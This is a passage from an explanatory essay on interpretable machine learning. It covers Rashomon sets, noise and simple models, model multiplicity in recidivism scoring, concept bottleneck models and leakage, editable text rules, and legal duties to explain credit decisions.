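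Suppose that all cut-offs from 52 to 83 are accurate enough to be in the Rashomon set. Three separate ten-year stretches fit into that range, for example 52–62, 62.5–72.5 and 73–83. Any ten-year stretch contains a multiple of ten, so there must be at least three good simple models (60, 70 and 80). If only cut-offs from 62 to 69 were good, no ten-year stretch would fit, so a good simple model would not be guaranteed, and in this case there would be none.

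For real models, distance is how much two models' predictions differ, and the stretches become balls in a space of models. If every complex model is within a distance *δ* of a simple one, every ball of radius *δ* contains a simple model. The Rashomon set's packing number is the largest number of these balls that fit inside it without overlapping, so the set contains at least that many simple models.

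The proof also assumes that similar models have similar errors. Otherwise the good models could be scattered so thinly among bad ones that no ball would fit.

### How noise produces more good models

The proof doesn't explain why the set should be large in the first place. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to noise, which here means randomness in the outcome that the features can't account for. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime, for example, may depend on whether he later finds a job. Their argument has four steps:

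1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of cases, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong for 26%. The variance of a yes-or-no error is *e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Training data become a worse guide to new cases. With 1,000 cases, a model's measured error typically differs from its true error by 0.9 percentage points without the noise and by 1.4 with it. A program that searches through many models is then more likely to pick one that was merely lucky.
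3. The analyst notices that complex models do worse on held-back data, and switches to simpler ones.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share are good. Each extra level of a decision tree creates some new good trees but far more bad ones.

Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this path. When they added noise to four datasets, the trees that did best on held-back data became shallower. On 19 datasets, simpler classes had a larger share of good models. When they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets without changing the class of trees, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, not on tight mathematical bounds.

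Rudin uses this argument to distinguish two kinds of machine learning problem. Predicting loan defaults, re-arrest or illness is noisy because two people with identical records can have different outcomes, and she expects complex neural networks to have little advantage there. She expects them to outperform simpler models on problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the same image always has the same correct label.

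The same distinction helps explain why post hoc explanations are often inaccurate. A black box always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so a simple model that imitates it is solving a noise-free problem. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an imitation will usually lose accuracy, even if an equally simple model trained on the real outcomes would not. Some problems are easy even without noise. For example, nearly every method can read the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, because the classes are so far apart.

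### How far the argument goes

Noise alone doesn't make a simple model competitive. Suppose the alarm with three switches, which sounds when an odd number are on, also malfunctions 20% of the time. With enough data, a tree with eight leaves will be right 80% of the time, but a GA2M will still be right only half the time, because no GA2M is close to the correct tree.

The closeness assumption matters as much as the noise. Rudin and colleagues defend it by noting that any collection of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep ones. But the equivalent tree may have far too many leaves to read, and how well a small tree approximates it depends on the data.

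In their experiments, Semenova and colleagues counted methods as performing similarly if they were within about five percentage points of each other. Among 10,000 patients, a five-point difference in accuracy is 500 extra mistakes. The difference between AUCs of 0.850 and 0.878, the rough estimates for an EBM and a leading foundation model, could easily fit within that margin. The theory can therefore be right that a simple model is nearly as good, while a hospital still has reason to care about the difference.

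Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That is hard to reconcile with foundation models' current lead on benchmarks of tabular data. One possible reason is that the second and third steps of the path depend on overfitting. More data lets an analyst use a more complex model with less overfitting, and a network that has already learned from millions of other tables may also overfit less on a new one. A better test of her claim would be to sort the benchmark datasets by how noisy their outcomes are and check whether the lead shrinks as noise increases.

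Even the "large" Rashomon sets are a tiny part of all possible models. On 38 datasets, Semenova and colleagues estimated the share of good models among trees with seven levels. They counted a share of about 10⁻³⁷% as large and 10⁻⁴⁰% or less as small. If 1% of complex models were good, 459 models picked at random would include a good one 99% of the time. At 10⁻³⁷%, it would take more than 10³⁹ models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of only about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees with four levels and 20 yes-or-no features, which is too few to expect a good one by luck. The simple models have to be spread through the space of all models in the right way. This is the closeness assumption, and it is hard to check.

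Since measuring the Rashomon set is difficult, Semenova and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb: if several standard methods score about the same, it is probably worth searching for a simple model. They compared logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which separate cases with a boundary that can be curved). On every dataset where the Rashomon ratio was large, the five had similar accuracy. But this is a correlation, and similar accuracy doesn't reliably indicate a large ratio, because the methods also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios. The test is also partly circular, because logistic regression and CART already produce fairly simple models. An analyst who finds that all five methods do equally well has therefore already found a simple model.

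The rule is more useful to someone who wants a simple model that also meets other requirements, such as risk that never falls with age. The theory doesn't provide a way to find that model, and finding the best small tree can take a very long time. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will be sensible. The asthma rule, for example, is extremely simple but not sensible.

### Equal scores, different features

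Equally accurate models can rely on very different information. Rudin and colleagues demonstrated this with FICO's data on loan applicants, on which several methods had AUCs of about 0.8. They scrambled one feature at a time, giving each applicant a value taken from someone else, and measured how much the model's error rose:

| Model | Outside credit-risk score | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
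|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Duke's readable model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The share of credit in use appears to matter most in the logistic regression, but it makes no measurable difference in the readable model. The features overlap, so a model can often get the same information from a different feature.

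The readable models also differ from one another. A tree with seven leaves and a GAM with 11 features are both right for about 72% of applicants, although the tree relies on combinations of features and the GAM scores each feature separately.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes how many near-best models there are, how much their predictions differ, and how much they rely on different features. The FICO figures measure only the last of these. Two models can use different features and still make the same prediction for nearly everyone.

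### Choosing a model instead of editing one

If many good models exist, an expert could look through them for one without bad rules. In the usual process, a program produces one model, the expert objects to something, and an analyst must turn the objection into a new requirement and rerun the program. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. They propose computing the whole Rashomon set first, so that meeting a new requirement only requires searching a list.

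TreeFARMS, released in 2022, was the first program to find every decision tree whose error, including a penalty for each leaf, is within the margin. Another program, TimberTrek, displays the results. Its developers used it to show 1,365 small trees that TreeFARMS had found for the Broward County re-arrest data. A criminologist could discard every tree in which more prior offences lower the predicted risk, then read some of the rest.

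No program can list all good GAMs, because the scores on a curve can take any value. Researchers instead describe the region of scores around the best model and sample from it. For one kind of linear model, Semenova and colleagues showed that this region is exactly an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. It is long and thin when features overlap, as in the example of asthma and inhaler use.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that find the extremes of the set of good models without listing every model. An expert could use such a method to find the highest asthma score among those models.

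Listing trees used to be very slow. PRAXIS, the program that Heile and colleagues introduced in 2026, speeds it up by estimating where good trees can be. For each question that could come next, a fast method completes the tree on both sides and adds up the errors and penalties. If the total is over the limit, PRAXIS drops the question. These are its times for trees with up to five levels, next to those of SORTeD, a program that finds the complete set:

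| Data | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Home-equity loans | 65 | 0.4 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Credit | 225 | 26 seconds | 18 hours |
| Customers who leave | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours |

PRAXIS can miss good trees because the fast method doesn't always find the best way to complete a tree. On the datasets where Heile and colleagues could check, it found more than 98% of the good trees on average.

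Trying different settings of an ordinary program is a less thorough way to get several good models. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which builds Rashomon sets across several kinds of model, gives a small regression example in which changing the settings finds only part of the set. Rosenberger and colleagues produced their 92 versions of the bicycle model by changing settings, so an expert who disliked all 92 might still have liked another equally accurate one.

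Filtering a large set of models is more promising than browsing it, because the program does the searching once the expert states what a sensible model must do. Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if a program organises them well. This seems optimistic, since the twelve doctors in Münster couldn't agree on which of eight graphs to keep.

Choosing a model from the list instead of editing one is most attractive for trees, because they are harder to edit than GAMs and each tree on the list is already complete and has a known error. An expert who edits a GAM has to supply the new scores, while one who chooses a GAM can use scores the program has fitted to the data.

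But the model an expert needs may not be in the set. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die under aggressive treatment, that 10% of all patients have asthma, and that the margin is 0.001 on the Brier score. (These figures are invented.) If a model predicts *p* for asthma patients and otherwise matches the best model, which predicts 5% for them, it stays in the set as long as

0.10 × (*p* − 0.05)² ≤ 0.001

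The margin allows any predicted risk of death from 0% to 15% for patients with asthma, so the set includes a model that treats asthma as dangerous and one that predicts asthma patients never die. The doctor can't tell from the hospital records which is right, and has to know already. If 40% of patients had asthma, the highest prediction allowed would be 10%. In either case, a doctor who thought the true risk at home was 20% would find no suitable model, and would have to edit one or accept a wider margin.

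### When good models disagree about a person

If several models are equally good, how a person is treated may depend on which one an official happened to choose. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this would happen in Catalonia's prisons, which have used a risk model called RisCanvi since 2009. Judges consider its ratings when deciding on parole.

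Researchers trained scorecards on thousands of past releases to predict who would return to prison on a new sentence within five years. Monotone constraints ensured that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. The researchers searched for scorecards that were about equally accurate and treated groups similarly, and found 78 that assigned very different points to the same features.

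When Singh and Castillo tested the 78 scorecards on 1,881 people released in 2019, two scorecards picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. If 78 models are each wrong about a third of people, they can agree as little as 55% of the time, because they may be wrong about different people. These scorecards agreed more often because they mostly made the same mistakes. But at least one scorecard disagreed with the others about roughly 30% of people, most of whom had scores near the cut-off.

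The researchers note that earlier studies often found much more disagreement, including on American re-arrest data. They suggest that their extra requirements may have excluded many of the models that would have disagreed. They examined only the scorecards their search found, so the full Rashomon set may contain more disagreement.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of other people that a model classifies correctly:

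| Model | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| One scorecard | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The scorecards almost match the boosted trees, as we would expect from Rudin's argument when the outcome is this noisy. Using each person's lowest score across the scorecards, rather than the score from a single scorecard, would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people but miss nearly 80 more reoffenders.

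Part of the policy's success probably comes from the training data. For the most recent years, Singh and Castillo could include people who had already reoffended, but not those who hadn't yet and still might within five years. So about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects for that.

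A hospital deciding which pneumonia patients to send home would have reason to use the highest score instead, since missing a sick patient is worse than an unnecessary admission. It would also have to inspect every model in the pool, because the highest score for a patient could come from any of them. Even if the models agreed that a patient was safe at home, they could all be wrong, because all of them could have learned the asthma rule.

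## Images and text: named concepts and editable rules

A doctor can judge a pneumonia model's curve for age because age means the same thing for every patient. A program could also fit a curve to each of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and a branch in the next. Nobody could say whether the curve for its brightness should rise or fall. Word positions in text have the same problem, since the tenth word of a contract might be "the" or "not".

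Researchers therefore put something readable between the raw input and the answer. For images, this is usually a set of named concepts, such as "bone spur". For text, it can be a list of word patterns.

### From pixels to concepts to an answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, is a neural network that turns an image *x* into a score for each named concept. The second, *f*, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

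prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*))

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built two such models. One grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other identifies 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images, but the finished model needs only the image.

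There are three ways to train the two parts:

1. **Independent.** The second part learns from the true concepts, as people labelled them.
2. **Sequential.** The first part is trained first, and the second part learns from its predicted concepts, mistakes included.
3. **Joint.** Both parts learn together, by minimising the error of the answer plus *λ* times the error of the concepts.

A small *λ* lets the program distort the concepts if that improves the answer. At zero, the result is an ordinary black box.

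An expert can change such a model in two ways. Suppose that the second part is a logistic regression with a baseline of −2, and that it predicts whether arthritis is severe (the figures are invented):

| | Narrow joint space | Bone spur | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | +1.5 | +2.0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Radiologist corrects this X-ray: no spur | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
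| Expert halves the weight of spurs for everyone | +1.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |

Correcting a finding affects only one patient. It differs from an ordinary case override because the radiologist corrects a single finding and the model still weighs them all. Changing how the model weighs the findings is a rule edit, which is possible only if that part of the model is readable. It was readable in Koh and colleagues' bird model, but in their X-ray model it was a small neural network. The part that detects findings in the image is a black box in both models, so a radiologist can see that the X-ray model detected a bone spur, but not why.

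### The accuracy cost on images

These are the errors that Koh and colleagues reported on test images:

| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists work out the grade from much the same concepts. The sequential model matched the black box's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the bottleneck added 2 to 7 wrong answers per 100.

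The concept bottleneck also gave some protection against a bad rule that nobody had found. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one kind of background in training, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The black box misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. Birds of many species have black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the network less likely to rely on any one of them.

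Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and newer methods ask a language model to propose them. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, had GPT-3.5 list concepts for each class, and used an object detector to label the training images. They built their model on CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, and let each prediction draw on only the five concepts that contributed most. The last column shows how many more mistakes the bottleneck model made than a classifier trained directly on CLIP's output:

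| Images | CLIP | With bottleneck | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 83.9% | 81.9% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten simple classes) | 98.0% | 97.5% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 87.5% | 84.1% | 27% |
| Textures | 82.1% | 75.6% | 36% |
| Food | 95.2% | 93.4% | 38% |
| Birds | 84.5% | 75.0% | 61% |
| Pet breeds | 95.1% | 91.2% | 80% |

The average loss was 3.9 percentage points. Relative to CLIP's errors, it was largest for birds and pet breeds, which often differ in details that are hard to name. The earlier rough calculation for tables gave an explainable boosting machine (EBM) about 23% more error than a leading foundation model, though that calculation used AUC. Rudin's argument about noise would lead us to expect a larger loss on images than on tables. CLIP dates from 2021, so the table shows the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, not how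 far these models are behind the best image models of 2026.

The loss in accuracy has shrunk quickly on some tasks. A 2023 method classified 53% of ImageNet photographs correctly with an older version of CLIP and a limit of five concepts. Under the same conditions, a 2024 method reached 60%, and Shi and colleagues reached 70%. But they did slightly worse than the 2024 method on birds. When they used one general list of 15,000 concepts, without training on the birds, accuracy was 36%, compared with 62% for CLIP, also without that training. They suspect that the list lacked the details that distinguish one bird from another.

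### What happens when people correct concepts

If corrections help enough, a doctor working with a slightly less accurate model could still get better answers. Koh and colleagues tested this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, because its second part had learned from true concepts.

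Such simulations tend to overstate how much corrections help. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so if most crows had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. A correction therefore partly reveals the species. Shi and colleagues strengthened the concepts labelled as present in each image, which raised accuracy on ImageNet from 82% to 87%. But for the training images, their detector had searched only for concepts on the list for the correct class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the corrections strongly hinted at the correct class. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which describes a method that classifies an image from a written caption, reports gains of 12 to 14 points from adding one concept to the caption. That concept came from the correct class, which a real user wouldn't know.

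Real people have gained much less. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 members of the public to spot fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
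| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, and people could change the concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people either form of concepts was not significantly better than showing them only the model's answer. But the concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw them got 68% of those emails right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which was better than with the answer alone, though the difference was only just statistically significant. However, this comparison removes less engaged people from only one of the two groups. The same exclusion made no difference on emails, which suggests to Bogani and colleagues that engagement isn't the whole explanation. Even on the sparrows, whose markings were clearly visible, people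 changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, along with 5% of the right ones. A simulation that corrects every mistake it selects therefore assumes users who are far more attentive than these.

Experts may do better, but the evidence is slight. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions, using a model that diagnosed seven of them correctly. The clinicians were right 78% of the time, whether or not they changed any concepts. They made 93 changes, about half of them apparently to explore how the model responded, and only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. No clinicians worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped them.

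### When a concept score carries hidden information

A correction can also make a prediction worse, even if the expert is right. A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose a model gives bone spurs a score of 0.9 when arthritis is severe and 0.7 when it is mild (invented figures again). The second part of the model can then learn to predict severe arthritis whenever the score is above 0.8. The model detects every spur and grades every knee correctly. But if a radiologist confirms the spur in a mild case by setting its score to 1, the prediction changes to severe.

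Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified people as male or female, in which the score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team. Leakage could also hide a rule as bad as the asthma rule. If most severe cases came from one hospital, the score for bone spurs might also reflect that hospital's markings on the X-ray, and an expert who read only the concept names and their weights would not see the problem.

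Good accuracy is no reassurance, and sometimes it is a warning. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts

or zero if the difference is negative. A model can beat that limit only by using information that the concepts aren't supposed to contain, unless its designers deliberately gave it another route to the answer.

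Having many concepts makes leakage easier. Shi and colleagues explain why with a little algebra. Let φ(*x*) be the list of numbers that a network computes from an image, and let *W* be the weights of an ordinary classifier that uses them. A bottleneck first multiplies φ(*x*) by concept weights *W*_C and then by answer weights *W*_F. If there are enough concepts, one can fill *W*_C with random numbers and still find a *W*_F for which

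*W*_F *W*_C φ(*x*) ≈ *W* φ(*x*)

The model is then about as accurate as the black box, although its "concepts" mean nothing.

Removing irrelevant concepts from a model for every image can show how much the model depends on them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests this on two models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, setting the contributions of clearly irrelevant concepts to zero. Removing 13 concepts from a standard linear model reduced its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, while removing five from the paper's own model reduced its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. The standard model therefore depended on concepts that an expert would delete for 11.3 percentage points of its accuracy.

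Correcting concepts in single cases is another way to test for leakage. Koh and colleagues trained one joint X-ray model with a very small *λ*, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that there must be leakage if corrections work badly, but there can be leakage even if they work well.

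The obvious way to reduce leakage is to allow only yes or no for each concept, which removes the decimal values that can carry extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that such models leak little but start out much less accurate, and improve slowly when someone corrects only a few concepts.

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). A list of concepts rarely contains everything that matters, so a model that uses only those concepts will miss relevant information. Several models that let extra information through respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage. The position paper argues that leakage is harmless if corrections don't erase the extra information and the model's information about each concept stays in that concept's own score.

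Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that conditions of this kind aren't enough. They construct examples that meet the conditions as closely as one likes, but where correcting a concept still increases the error by any chosen amount. They worry most about partial corrections, because a busy doctor will check a few concepts, not hundreds. For example, two mistakes can cancel out, so correcting only one makes the answer worse. They add a penalty during training whenever one more correction increases the error. Combined with an existing method that trains the model to do well once every concept is correct, the penalty made harmful corrections rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

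It is hard to know how far these results apply to hospitals. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. For five of the ten most popular datasets, they saw no clear practical benefit in correcting a concept. Only one of the ten consists of text.

### Text rules that people can edit

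In another line of research, on text, people edit the rules themselves. A rule that looks for certain words either matches a sentence or doesn't, so its output has no decimals that could carry hidden information.

In *SnapToGrid* (2016), Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and colleagues trained a logistic regression to find events in biomedical papers, such as one protein binding to another. They then turned each feature into a rule and rounded its weight to a whole number of votes, like the points in a scorecard. Two doctoral students in linguistics edited the rules for an hour without seeing the data. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of reported events that are correct) and recall (the share of real events found) and has a maximum of 100.

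| Version | Features or rules | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full statistical model | 1,190,029 | 40.3 |
| Reduced statistical model | 10,926 | 35.7 |
| Converted to rules | 10,926 | 32.6 |
| Edited by the students | 8,868 | 34.8 |

Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues conclude that the edited rules perform similarly to the statistical model they started from. That is true of the reduced model, but the full model still scored 5.5 points higher. The students made the rules more general, which raised recall from 22% to 26% and lowered precision from 63% to 52%. Because no one could read 8,868 rules in an hour, the students sampled them at random and looked for repeated mistakes.

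Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *HEIDL*, aimed for a much shorter list. A program learned 188 weighted rules for recognising sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. Four IBM data scientists then each spent about half an hour choosing and editing rules, and kept between five and eight. The training sentences came from IBM's own contracts and the test sentences from other companies' contracts:

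| Model | F1 on other companies' contracts |
|---|---|
| All 188 weighted rules, unedited | 67 |
| Four people's edited rules combined | 55 |
| Neural network | 44 |
| Best learned rules, chosen automatically | 41 |
| One person's edited rules, on average | 32 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the edited rules beat the neural network, but this took the combined work of at least two people. A single person's rules were worse on average, and results varied widely between people. Cutting the 188 weighted rules to a list that anyone could read lowered performance by at least 12 points.

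### Rules written by a language model

Writing good text rules by hand takes weeks. In *RuleChef* (2026), Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) hand most of that work to a language model, which then plays no part in the predictions. Their main task was to find personal information in court decisions so that someone could remove it:

1. The language model Kimi-K2.6 receives 800 or so labelled passages and writes rules that match patterns of characters, such as a number followed by the name of a month.
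2. The program runs the rules, groups their mistakes and asks the language model for repairs.
3. It tests each repair on passages it has held back, and keeps the repair only if F1 doesn't fall or precision improves.

When two rules with the same priority conflict, the program compares their precision on the held-back passages. To allow for chance, it uses the lower bound of each rule's 95% confidence interval and prefers the rule with the higher bound. A rule that was right both times it matched has a lower bound of only about 34%, so the program would prefer a rule that was right 95 times out of 100, which has a lower bound of 89%.

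The whole process took about 12 minutes. The finished rules needed less than a thousandth of a second per passage, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the language model.

The rules extracted dates, quantities and case numbers, which follow regular formats, more accurately than the same language model did when asked to find them directly. The language model did better on names, places and other items that depend on meaning. The rules were more accurate than GLiNER2, a ready-made neural extractor, on both kinds of item.

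They did much worse than a neural network trained for the task. On 127 complete court decisions, the results were:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 22 learned rules | 74% | 72% |
| Longformer, trained on 1,013 decisions | 84% | 92% |
| RoBERTa, not trained for this task | 44% | 91% |

Out of 1,000 pieces of personal information, the rules would miss about 280 and the trained network about 80. That is far larger than the usual loss with an EBM on tables, and a court trying to protect witnesses could hardly accept it. Part of the gap may come from the training data, since the rules were learned from short passages and the network from whole decisions.

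On a simpler task, sorting customers' questions to a bank, the rules were 98% precise but covered only 62% of the questions. The language model sorted 98% of all the questions correctly. A bank could use the rules where they apply and the language model elsewhere, but it would then rely on a black box for the harder cases.

Kovács and colleagues also tested how easily people can repair the rules. They read the list themselves, found three faulty rules and wrote a sentence about each. The rule for quantities, for example, was matching case numbers such as 1432/03. The language model revised the rules in 92 seconds:

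| Type of information | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Case numbers and other codes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates (no comment) | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details (no comment) | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Scores vary by about 3 points between runs, so only the improvement for quantities is clear. That gain is large for one sentence of advice, but the advice came from people who had built the system. The small fall for demographic details is a reason for caution, because nobody had asked for a change there. An expert who asks a language model to rewrite a rule has to check the rest of the list too, unlike someone who redraws one curve of an additive model.

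## When a less accurate model is worth choosing

A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box loses some accuracy, which it can roughly measure, but gains protection against faults it might otherwise never notice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people can do with the readable model and how well they could test the black box.

### Faults nobody is looking for

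The Pittsburgh team rejected its neural network because the asthma rule suggested there might be other faults nobody could see. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a similar case from radiology. Researchers discovered that their neural network was using the word "portable", which appeared on some X-rays and showed only what kind of machine had taken them. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the word probably helped the network predict disease. The network's accuracy could have dropped at a hospital that bought different machines.

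But these researchers found the fault in a black box, and Rudin accepts that a post hoc explanation would have been enough to reveal it. Her example is good evidence that accurate models can contain absurd rules, but weaker evidence that finding them requires a readable model.

### Manhole fires in New York

From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The messy data included dispatchers' typed notes about reported trouble, accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s, and the results of a new inspection programme. On any fixed version of the dataset, the team's algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%.

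The team gained much more by improving the data. Rudin credits these improvements partly to the power engineers' comments on the team's logistic regression models. The team corrected errors and found that some of its assumptions about how the data had arisen were false. Its most accurate final models were small and had meaningful features. Rudin concludes that readability can increase accuracy, and that comparisons on a fixed dataset don't show this because nobody can go back and fix the data.

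She gives no figure for the improvement in either account. A team could use a readable model to clean its data, then train a black box on the result. Switching to the black box would have gained almost nothing in New York, but it might gain more on the many tabular datasets where foundation models now have a clear lead. The manhole project is therefore a strong reason to build a readable model first, but a weaker reason to use it for the final predictions.

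### Telling people why they were refused

American lenders who refuse an applicant must send an adverse action notice. Under the official commentary of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal, but no fixed number of them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

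With an additive model, the lender can take the reasons directly from the risk score. Suppose missed payments add 0.9 to an applicant's score, heavy credit card use adds 0.6 and a short credit history adds 0.1. The first two are clearly the principal reasons. With a black box, the lender needs a post hoc method to divide the prediction among the features, and different methods can divide it differently.

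The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give applicants specific reasons for adverse decisions. Lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), but the law it interpreted still requires lenders to give accurate reasons. A lender who can get accurate reasons from a black box may use one.

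The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position in a 2025 judgment, available from the legal database BAILII. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, however complex the calculation. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

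A lender who gave an applicant all 56 graphs of an additive model would therefore probably fail this test, while a lender with a black box could pass it by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. Rudin considers such explanations inadequate for important decisions. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" is true of the model, but the smallest change that matters can differ from person to person. The explanation also doesn't help anyone consider facts that the model lacks.

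### Who answers for a mistake

The Austrian case also shows why people want a record of how a decision was made. The credit company told the woman it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month. Without a record of that assessment, she couldn't tell whether to dispute her data, the formula or the phone company's decision.

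A hospital can keep a fuller record with a readable model than with a black box. If a patient with asthma dies after the model recommends home treatment, the hospital can trace the recommendation to particular scores and to the person who approved them. With a black box, the hospital can save the inputs, model version and prediction, and rerun the case exactly. That would reveal a mistyped blood pressure, but not which learned pattern led to the recommendation.

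Rudin adds that complicated models invite mistyped inputs. She takes COMPAS to need more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%

For a model with six inputs, the number that the company behind COMPAS gives for its risk score, it is 6%.

More broadly, she objects that a company can profit from a model without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. A typing error may keep someone in prison for extra years, while the company loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from a company called BreezoMeter that described the air quality as good while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders never learned why the ratings were wrong.

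COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. A company can keep a ten-line scorecard secret just as easily, so a rule requiring readable models would also have to require access to them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the EU adopted the Act partly because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, and so can't easily judge whether it treated someone unfairly. The Act's main duties on transparency and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring.

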